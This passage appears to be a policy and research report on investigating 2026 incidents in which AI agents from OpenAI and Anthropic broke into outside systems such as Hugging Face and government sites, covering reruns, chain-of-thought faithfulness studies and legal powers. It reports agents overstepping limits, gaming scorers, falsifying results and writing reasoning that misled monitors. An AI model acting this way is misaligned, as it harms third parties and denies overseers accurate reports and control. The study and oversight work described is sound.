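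The statements differ most in their assessments. Anthropic wrote that the incidents in its report had "minimal real-world impact", while the police called the delay of over two months unacceptable. According to the dates in the police statement, Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it, so slow detection caused most of the delay.

An outsider who found this tip in a spam folder would have had almost no chance of tracing it to Anthropic, because Claude wrote plausibly and left no name. The agents on the German wiki, by contrast, used names like "OpenAIResearcher". Public attribution therefore works best on agents that identify themselves, and outsiders' counts of incidents by developer may partly reflect which developer's agents do so most often.

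### Why a victim's silence proves little

When Anthropic disclosed the break-in in July, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed it. An unwanted message or a burst of requests is even easier to overlook.

If victims rarely notice incidents, their silence is only weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that victims notice and report three incidents in ten. An investigator who thought there was a 10% chance that an agent had broken into a company, and then heard nothing from the company, should lower that estimate only to about 7%.

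Victims can also check their records and give a reassuring answer to a narrower question. The Education Department found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases. That fits Transluce's finding that the attack failed, but it does not show that the department noticed the attack at the time. The traffic had come through an archive, so in the department's logs it would probably have appeared to come from Portugal.

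Some victims know they were affected but prefer not to speak publicly. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* explains that Anthropic's October report leaves several government agencies unnamed at their request, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

A victim that knows what to look for can find a lot of evidence in its own records. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, searched its records after incidents elsewhere had become public. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the foundation found test edits, a few changes to a citation tool that looked like attempts to misuse it, and millions of automated requests that it attributed to OpenAI's agents. The requests may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May, about five months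 before Wikimedia disclosed this. Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, complained of the effort needed to investigate and attribute the activity, and asked companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify. That would also help investigators, although an agent trying to get around a restriction may stop identifying itself.

### Standards for investigating from a distance

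Human rights investigators have worked from publicly available evidence for years, because governments often keep them away from the scene. The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2020, sets common standards for this work. Under the protocol, investigators should develop several working hypotheses, so that they do not only collect support for the one they favour, and should check each item's source, technical data and content separately.

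A web page can change or disappear at any time, so under the protocol investigators should also save its address, its underlying code, an image of the whole page and any files in it. They should record who collected the material and when, and a hash of it.

Soon after the report appeared, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* noted that the German wiki was unavailable. The researchers had already published a copy of the agents' posts, without personal information, and invited others to analyse it. While the site is down, readers have to trust the researchers about what they removed. An early copy also helps guard against hoaxes, because once the news was out, anyone could have posted messages on a neglected wiki in the style of an OpenAI agent.

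Under the protocol, investigators should also protect themselves and other people. Anyone who opened the wiki added their network address to its public log, so the researchers put a warning beside the link.

Remote inquiries can reach firm conclusions even about physical events. On 4 April 2017 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, an opposition-held town in Syria. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on such weapons, judged the town too dangerous to visit. Its fact-finding mission interviewed witnesses, attended autopsies in a neighbouring country and analysed samples from victims. People from the area also gave it samples of soil and other material, but the mission could not vouch for how these had been handled beforehand.

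Syria's government, which denied carrying out the attack, gave the mission samples that it said came from the same place. Both sets showed signs of sarin, a nerve agent. Either side might have tampered with its own samples, but the two had opposing interests and were unlikely to have colluded to produce the same result. The mission concluded in its June 2017 report that people had been exposed to sarin or a similar substance, and that this amounted to the use of a chemical weapon.

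The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. A joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW took up that question and blamed the Syrian government in October 2017, also without visiting the town. Part of its evidence was that impurities in the sarin matched those in ingredients from Syria's stockpile. The OPCW could make this comparison because Syria had declared and surrendered the stockpile several years earlier.

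Investigators of AI incidents seldom have a reference sample of authenticated transcripts from each developer's models. An outside body that already held one could compare it with the messages and code that unknown agents leave on public sites. It would have to allow for patterns that many models share, but it could start without waiting for the developer to confirm that the agents were its own.

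## Finding causes without the model or its training data

A transcript can show what an agent did and what reasons it wrote down, but not what caused the behaviour. One agent in the Hugging Face attack noted that hacking outside infrastructure went beyond its task, then continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". METR could establish that the agent continued and quote its reason, but finding out why the model accepted such a reason would require experimenting on the model or studying its training.

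METR's team could not study the internal model because OpenAI had encrypted it, and the agreed scope excluded training. The team could describe most of what the agents did and wrote, and explain how impossible tasks had pushed them towards cheating, but it could not say why these agents responded to an impossible task by attacking another company.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The best evidence is that they already had the answers. An ExploitGym task requires an agent to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke into the target program. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, one agent suggested that they could calculate the flags from public information about the benchmark. Another agent later extracted its real flag and confirmed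 that it matched the calculated one.

Agents did not submit these flags because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. A second copy of the flag was useless to them for that reason, but the scorer's source code might show them how to get the flag accepted.

A full solution was still worth stealing if the task was possible, because it would show how to get the flag by the permitted route. But many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible.

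The behaviour of one leading coordinator also fits METR's reading. It sent agents to check whether Hugging Face's servers might supply the programs the agents had to attack, which would let them substitute easier versions. They found no connection, and the coordinator then seemed to give up on the attack. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

The AI-made labels are weaker evidence. They cover 100 agents that joined between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, so they leave out those that had started the attack. Besides the scorer and solutions, 66 agents showed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, 44 in exploring whatever they could find, and 21 in helping other agents. The labels list an average of 3.7 reasons per agent, so METR's ranking depends on which one Sol judged to be the main reason. If 16 of the roughly 60 agents it labelled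 as mainly interested in the scorer actually wanted solutions or other agents' records, the order would reverse. That many errors are possible, because METR thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Another agent's records might contain a solution, clues about the scorer, or both.

OpenAI favours the other reading, that agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred it might host solutions. The Decoder had described the goal the same way in July. OpenAI reports that on 8 July agents were already asking on the board for material about its evaluation exercises in Hugging Face repositories. In May an agent in a training run had searched Hugging Face for a missing file, reasoning that the exercise might have come from there. The agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and became a leading coordinator, wrote that it might find earlier agents' hidden logs for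 its exact task.

Both readings may be right about different stages. Agents could have first gone to Hugging Face to look for task material, and the scorer could have become the main reason to go there by the time hundreds of them joined. An investigator could test this without relying on the agents' reasoning by checking Hugging Face's logs for which files the agents opened first and what they searched for inside those files.

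### How far written reasoning can be trusted

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led to the model's answer or action. Researchers can test this by introducing a known influence on the model and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models mention the hints that change their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded a wrong answer and included a hint pointing to it. The models learned to exploit these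 hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one AI model to detect cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

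The difference is probably due to how much the model needs to write. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but a complicated hack takes planning that is hard to do without writing it out. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a similar argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). All of these experiments used much older models than those in the 2026 incidents, so the percentages may not apply to the newer models.

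If the argument is right, the reasoning METR read is good evidence of what the agents planned to look for, because they needed those plans to carry out a long attack. It is weaker evidence of why they thought the attack was acceptable, since an agent could decide to continue first and write a justification afterwards. In METR's favour, the agents didn't seem to expect the scorer to read their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought.

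Anthropic found strong signs of after-the-fact justification in its Mythos 5 incident, in which the model kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. It showed separate copies of the model each result the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. The original had clearly recognised evidence of real systems only three times, in about 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original could ignore the question. But the original had explicitly treated 72% of the results as part of a simulation.

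Anthropic also paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. The model said they might 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%. Its answers also changed with the wording of the question, so an investigator who asked only once could have reached a very different conclusion depending on the phrasing.

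Written reasoning can mislead AI readers too. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with the chain of thought included, and about 50% with it removed. Claims in the reasoning that nothing was real had misled the monitor. METR also relied on an AI reader, and could have tested for this problem by running some of its searches with the reasoning removed.

Anthropic also looked for evidence inside the model, using a tool that turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, into short descriptions in ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes fabricated.

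### Rerunning the model from a chosen point

Experiments can test what influences a model's behaviour without taking its word for it. Models choose each word partly at random, so the same model can continue the same transcript in different ways. An investigator can use this to compare how often it misbehaves under different conditions:

1. Choose a point just before the model made the decision of interest, and restore everything it had seen and written up to then.
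2. Let it continue, say, 100 times, with simulated replies in place of the real internet.
3. Decide in advance what counts as an attack, and grade each run without knowing which version it came from.
4. Change one thing, such as a single instruction, and repeat the process.

Suppose that the model attacks in 40 of 100 runs when its instructions say "do whatever it takes", and in 10 of 100 when that phrase is missing. The difference is 30 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, is

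√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 100) ≈ 0.057

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 times this figure, or about 19 to 41 points. If the phrase had no effect, a difference this large would appear by chance in roughly one in a million experiments. With only ten runs of each version, four attacks with one version and one with the other would be weak evidence, because a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 30% of the time.

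The result would show that the phrase makes this model more likely to attack from this point in the transcript. At least 30 of the 40 attacks would not have happened without the phrase, since the model attacks in only 10 of 100 runs when it is absent. If the real incident was a typical run of this kind, there is at least a 75% chance that the phrase was necessary for the attack. The attacks in the 10% of runs without the phrase must have some other explanation. The experiment would not show why the model is so sensitive to the phrase, which is a question about training.

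Anthropic ran many comparisons like this on its first three incidents.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | Acting outside the sandbox | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of what was in scope, immediately before the decision | Stopping | 0% | 90% |
| Internal research model | Replaced a real company's name and details with obviously fake ones | Stopping within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |
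| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | Engaging with the target | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Engaging with the target | 69% | 23% |

The first row is the most troubling. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading a malicious package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of runs without the added signs and 88% with them, but it was no less likely to act. So its stated belief that the internet was simulated can't have been the main thing that allowed it to continue. Telling it outright that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

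The reminder of scope also lost its effect quickly. When Anthropic inserted it three turns before the decision instead of immediately before, the model stopped in only 40% of runs. Anthropic suspects that the model continues partly because it has already been acting that way. Nobody could have identified this cause from the model's reasoning, because the model never mentioned it.

For Opus 4.7, permission mattered far more than realism. Realism may still have had an effect, even though the two figures in the table are similar. The published percentages are consistent with 48 runs of each version, and with so few runs, a real reduction of up to about 21 points could have gone unnoticed.

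Reruns can also correct the impression left by a single transcript. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the internal research model had scanned roughly 9,000 targets, then stopped its attack when it realised it was in an unrelated cloud account. But when Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

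How reassuring this is depends on whether each decision to continue is independent of the ones before. If the model has a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, the chance that it has stopped after n stretches is

1 − (1 − 0.055)^n

which passes 50% after 13 stretches. But if a model that has once decided to continue tends to stick with that decision, it could carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

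It also tested whether the model had continued because its instructions gave it no way out. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding that its original target had shut down. This option might have prevented the incident, but its absence doesn't explain why the model attacked strangers rather than stop without permission.

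All of these experiments are artificial to some extent. Another Claude model wrote the simulated replies in the longer reruns, and the model under test started from a transcript that already contained its earlier behaviour. A second set of experiments avoided this by starting afresh in simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the situation was fake.

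### Looking for the cause in training

To trace a tendency back to training, an investigator can give the same test to several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. If the model attacks in 5% of runs at one checkpoint and 40% at the next, something in the training between them probably strengthened the tendency.

Anthropic similarly tested for biased reasoning, in which a model argues its way to a convenient conclusion. It ran 12 scenarios five times each and had another model score the results from 1 to 10 (worst). Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end, while Mythos 5.1 stayed below 2 throughout. This is good evidence that training reduced the problem in Opus 5. It is weaker evidence about the incident, because the checkpoints Anthropic plotted came from the two newer models, not Mythos 5.

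The company also searched its training runs for examples. An AI classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and about 2% towards the end. In the most common kind, the model broke a rule because the tests would not check for it. Only about 0.025% of episodes showed the pattern from the incident, where the model excused bad behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which could not be solved in the intended way.

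The mild behaviour did not become more common, so Anthropic concluded that its training does not seem to reward the behaviour directly. That is reasonable for the flagged behaviour overall, but the average could hide a rise in a few faulty tasks. An investigator could check more directly by comparing the rewards of flagged and unflagged episodes within the same task. If the flagged episodes earned more, training would have encouraged the behaviour on that task.

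The strongest test is to train a model differently and see whether its behavior changes. For an earlier study, Anthropic had trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. It then put this model in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with a message board and notes from other agents. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested did.

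This shows that such training can make a model willing to attack, but not that it did so at OpenAI. OpenAI's own account suggests several possible causes, including the earlier message board and the model's training in collaboration. Episodes during training could also have contributed. On 8 May, for example, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, and tried to break into Artifactory to get internet access.

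OpenAI could begin by testing checkpoints from before and after 12 May, when the first message appeared, in a simulated ExploitGym with a message board. A jump in attacks would suggest that the cause lay in that period, but OpenAI was training the model on many other things then. To isolate the cause, it would have to train two copies of one early checkpoint, leaving the message-board episodes out of one copy's training. METR's July proposal included this kind of experiment, but it is expensive, and only a company with the checkpoints, the data and the computing power can do it.

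### How much of Anthropic's assessment outsiders could repeat

Anthropic concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, which it defines as a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. It found no single root cause and no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. It considered the incidents more severe cases of known problems rather than a new kind of misalignment.

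The reruns support the first conclusion well, but they give much weaker support to Anthropic's view that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, because most of the experiments involved hacking exercises. In other simulated tasks, such as software and data engineering, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary of its sandbox in about 60% of runs. Those tasks couldn't be completed any other way, and Anthropic doesn't know how often ordinary users set tasks like that.

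Outsiders could check parts of this, with different amounts of help from the company.

| Step | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| Reading Mythos 5's reasoning and actions | The transcript that Anthropic published |
| Asking fresh copies to judge each result | Access to Mythos 5, probably without its hacking filters |
| Restarting Mythos 5 from an edited transcript | The same, plus permission to insert earlier reasoning and results |
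| Rerunning the internal research model | Access that only Anthropic can arrange |
| Simulating similar exercises | Petri, Anthropic's public auditing tool, which is simpler than its internal version |
| Examining activations | The model's weights, or Anthropic's agreement to run the analysis |
| Searching training episodes | Anthropic's training records |

The filters might stop an outsider with an ordinary account from ever reaching the decision they want to study. Anthropic ran the incident transcripts through the filters it uses with three of its other models, and the filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the models in the transcripts had done anything wrong.

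Outside investigators also can't safely substitute a similar model. When Anthropic tested several models from the decision point in the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of runs, while Opus 5 declined every time. On the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined. A substitute could therefore make the original model look much better or much worse than it was.

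METR had yet to carry out its own investigation of these incidents when Anthropic published its assessment. The investigation was also to cover the fourth incident, which Anthropic had examined only briefly. In that incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by mistake. It tried to abort the task and then tried seven more times to give up, but a fault in the test set-up kept it from stopping. Anthropic's summary of the agreement mentions access to transcripts and staff but not permission to run the models, which METR would need to check the reruns independently.

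### Testing a model that the developer keeps

Outsiders can experiment on a model without having its weights. The simplest arrangement is remote access, in which the model stays on the company's machines and the investigator sends it text and receives its replies. METR already had this access to Sol, as well as transcripts of Sol agents, so it was close to being able to rerun part of the attack. However, METR doesn't list reruns among its main methods, and the results would have applied only to Sol, which accounted for few of the attackers.

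If an experiment requires the model's activations or training data, the investigator can write the code and have the company run it. The company can return summary statistics, such as the share of training episodes that match a description, without disclosing the episodes. OpenAI did something like this when it repeated METR's tracing test on a larger sample. But the company sees the test in advance, and the investigator has to trust that it ran the code unchanged on the right data.

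A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read, can reduce this problem. The company loads the model, the investigator loads the test, and the enclave releases only results that both have agreed to share. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of a secret one. It therefore showed that the method could work in principle, but not that it is practical for thousands of long reruns on a model as large as those in these incidents.

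With each of these methods, the developer still chooses which model answers. It could supply a later version trained not to show the problem, or add hidden instructions telling the model to avoid it. A developer might do this without intending fraud. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and it reached second place. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and the version the public could download later ranked far lower.

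Statistical tests can sometimes detect a substitution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compared the output of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with output from the weights Meta had published. The output of 11 services differed measurably. The method needs a trusted sample for comparison, and for a secret model, the incident transcripts could provide one. An investigator would feed the model the beginning of a transcript and calculate how likely it was to write what followed:

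average log-probability = (1/n) × Σ log P(token i | everything before it)

Here n is the number of tokens the agent wrote. The original model should assign fairly high probability to its own text, and a different model will usually assign it a lower one. If the developer had saved the probabilities during the original run, the investigator could compare them token by token, which would be a much stricter check. A slightly retrained copy might still pass the looser test, and a company could train a replacement on the transcripts.

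Investigators could confirm that a model was the one involved in an incident if the developer had sent an outsider a hash of the weights beforehand and hardware attestation could show that the enclave had loaded the same file. OpenAI has not reported sharing such a hash for its internal model. An investigator who gained access now could probably establish that the model closely resembled the one in the transcripts, but would have to take OpenAI's word that it was identical.

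The experiment may still be possible, since OpenAI said it had encrypted the model, not deleted it. Running the model again would carry some risk, given what it did to Hugging Face. But it wouldn't need an internet connection, because another model can supply the replies that would otherwise come from the internet, as in Anthropic's experiments.

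## What legal powers add

METR could ask OpenAI for records but could not compel it to provide them. A law can give outsiders more leverage, but how much depends on whether it requires developers to report, requires them to be audited, or grants a power to investigate.

A duty to report requires a company to tell an authority that something has happened. The company decides whether the event meets the legal definition and writes the account itself, so it can report only what it has noticed. A duty to be audited requires the company to let an outsider check, usually once a year, whether it meets a standard. The auditor sees original records, but the company usually hires the auditor, and the standard determines what the auditor examines. A power to investigate lets an official decide what to ask about a particular event and require answers.

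Few agencies have every investigative power, and each would have filled a different gap in the August inquiry.

| Power | What it could have added in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Demand records | The incident ticket from 27 June, and internal messages about restarting the tests |
| Question staff under oath | Separate accounts from each person who responded to the June alert |
| Enter premises | A direct search of OpenAI's storage, without relying on OpenAI to select transcripts |
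| Order the preservation of evidence | Copies of the compromised machines' disks from before OpenAI reimaged them |

Legal powers also make a company's statements somewhat more credible. Knowingly lying to a federal investigator is a crime in the United States, and falsifying records to obstruct a federal inquiry can bring up to 20 years in prison. But these penalties only deter people from knowingly deceiving investigators. They would not have stopped AI agents from falsifying results in 96 transcripts, or corrected OpenAI staff's honest but mistaken belief that every version of the internal model was off.

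### Reports and audits under state law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the act defines as one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
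- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The attack injured nobody, so only the clause on deception could plausibly apply. The agents tried to deceive a scorer, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the scorer was part of a test and not one of the company's controls, or that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a disaster that kills dozens of people or costs a billion dollars. Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California's law and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

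A report would have added little anyway. Large developers have 15 days from discovery to file one, or less if someone's life is at risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after it had told the public. The code, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Officials may share the report within government, but it is exempt from California's public records law, so independent researchers could not use it to check the company's public account.

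New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same pattern, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both take effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover the July attack. They shorten the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. According to Illinois Senate Democrats, developers in Illinois will have 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

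Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which the other two states do not (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to Latham & Watkins, this duty starts in 2028 and applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

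The Illinois auditor will assess whether the developer complies with the act, which requires it, among other things, to publish and implement a safety framework. The audit could expose a recurring weakness, such as employees closing alerts without telling the people responsible for handling incidents. But an auditor who arrives months after an attack to check compliance has no duty to reconstruct it. The public will also see only a redacted version of the audit report, so outsiders will still have trouble judging what the company removed.

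### Europe's power to demand records

The EU AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce its demands for information.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to hand over the documentation that the act obliges it to keep, and any further information needed to assess its compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. The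 Commission can ask for access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including its source code. A provider that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These articles could give the Commission access to much of what METR's agreement excluded, including training records. They do not let officials enter a developer's offices or question its engineers under oath. The Commission would still depend on the company to search its own systems, but could fine it for an incomplete answer.

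It is less clear whether the powers cover the Hugging Face attack. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official argued that the rules still apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some legal experts disagree.

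The Commission has a stronger case for the records of GPT-5.6 Sol than for those of the internal model. Sol was a commercial product, so the exemption for unreleased models should not cover its transcripts. If a court accepted the narrower reading of the act, the Commission might be able to demand only the records of the Sol agents, though most of the attacking agents ran on the internal model.

| Law | Duty to report | Duty to be audited | Would it have opened the Hugging Face records to officials? |
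|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days | None | No: the harm probably fell short, and a report is only a summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | Within 72 hours, from 2027 | None | No: not yet in force |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Within 72 hours, from 2027 | Annual, from 2028 | No: not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, without undue delay | No annual audit, but outside testing of very capable models | Yes for Sol, from 2 August 2026; disputed for the internal model |

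The Commission began using its powers soon after it got them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests sent on 29 August. One set, sent to developers, covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The widely reported figure of 30 companies is therefore a poor guide to how many had to answer questions about safety.

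OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their July disclosures before the public heard of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the Commission still did not know how many incidents there had been on 6 November, when it asked both companies for the number, which ones had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, acknowledged in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A reporting deadline cannot solve that problem, because a company cannot report an incident it does not know about.

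Virkkunen described these requests as the first step and said investigations were also possible, though some newspapers called the requests themselves an investigation. The Commission was still analysing the answers to its August questions when it sent the November ones.

### Subpoenas and political demands in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has stronger powers to gather evidence but a narrower remit. On 30 September it confirmed that it had been investigating AI companies since the summer. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the agency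 demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

The FTC could obtain the internal messages and sworn statements that METR never had. It could compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its engineers knew at the time. But the FTC's authority comes from consumer protection law, which is poorly suited to finding out why agents attacked another business. If the FTC established that OpenAI had not misled anyone, it would have little reason to rerun the model or trace its behaviour to training.

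In September, before the agency sent its demands, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the transcript in which an agent noted that the user had not authorised it to touch Hugging Face. By early November the FTC had not announced a date for the testimony or any formal action against either company.

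Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also covers METR. If the FTC demands an evaluator's notes and drafts, it may learn what a developer had removed from a report before publication. Developers would then have a reason to show evaluators less.

Congress can also compel evidence, but a committee must issue the subpoena. A senator's letter is only a request. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and, with Senator Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Covino and colleagues had suggested questions for Congress that would suit such an inquiry: whether OpenAI had followed its own rules for escalating incidents, how often each developer's internal agents had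 exceeded their authority in the past year, and how many of those events the companies had disclosed to anyone.

Australia's parliament held a hearing on an AI incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A parliamentary committee can summon witnesses in Australia, and the law limits how their evidence can be used against them in court, which may help them speak freely. But the committee cannot easily compel an engineer in San Francisco to testify. A government whose systems an agent has entered may therefore have good records of the damage but no way to make the developer hand over its transcripts.

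The White House relied on political pressure. On 9 October Anthropic told the Super Intelligence Force, a group President Trump had set up to oversee AI policy, that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation. The group's leaders replied that all AI companies must immediately disclose such incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". In their statement, they did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

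Officials added a detail that Anthropic had left out of its public report. A State Department official told Axios that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, 19 of them in August. The department had processed none of them. But the Force only repeated what Anthropic had told it about whether the activity had stopped.

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems, but no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

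### Bills before Congress

Three bills introduced in the House of Representatives would create firmer duties, but none would set up a body to investigate the causes of incidents.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably have covered the July attack more clearly than the state laws do. Developers would have seven days to report events such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight, even if no one was hurt, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The Department of Commerce would decide which models were capable enough to be covered, and would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

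The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, combines incident reporting with independent audits. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, says the government would license competing organisations to check developers and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved inadequate. Competition might encourage better methods, but if developers choose their own verifier, it could also encourage leniency that the government might discover only after a serious failure.

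The act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that another sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought the wider package of AI bills could be ready for a floor vote in December.

The AI Kill Switch Act goes furthest in securing evidence. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model after certain incidents, including ones in which a model hid its actions from monitoring. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, a developer given such an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operational records. Officials could then carry out audits, on-site inspections and forensic reviews.

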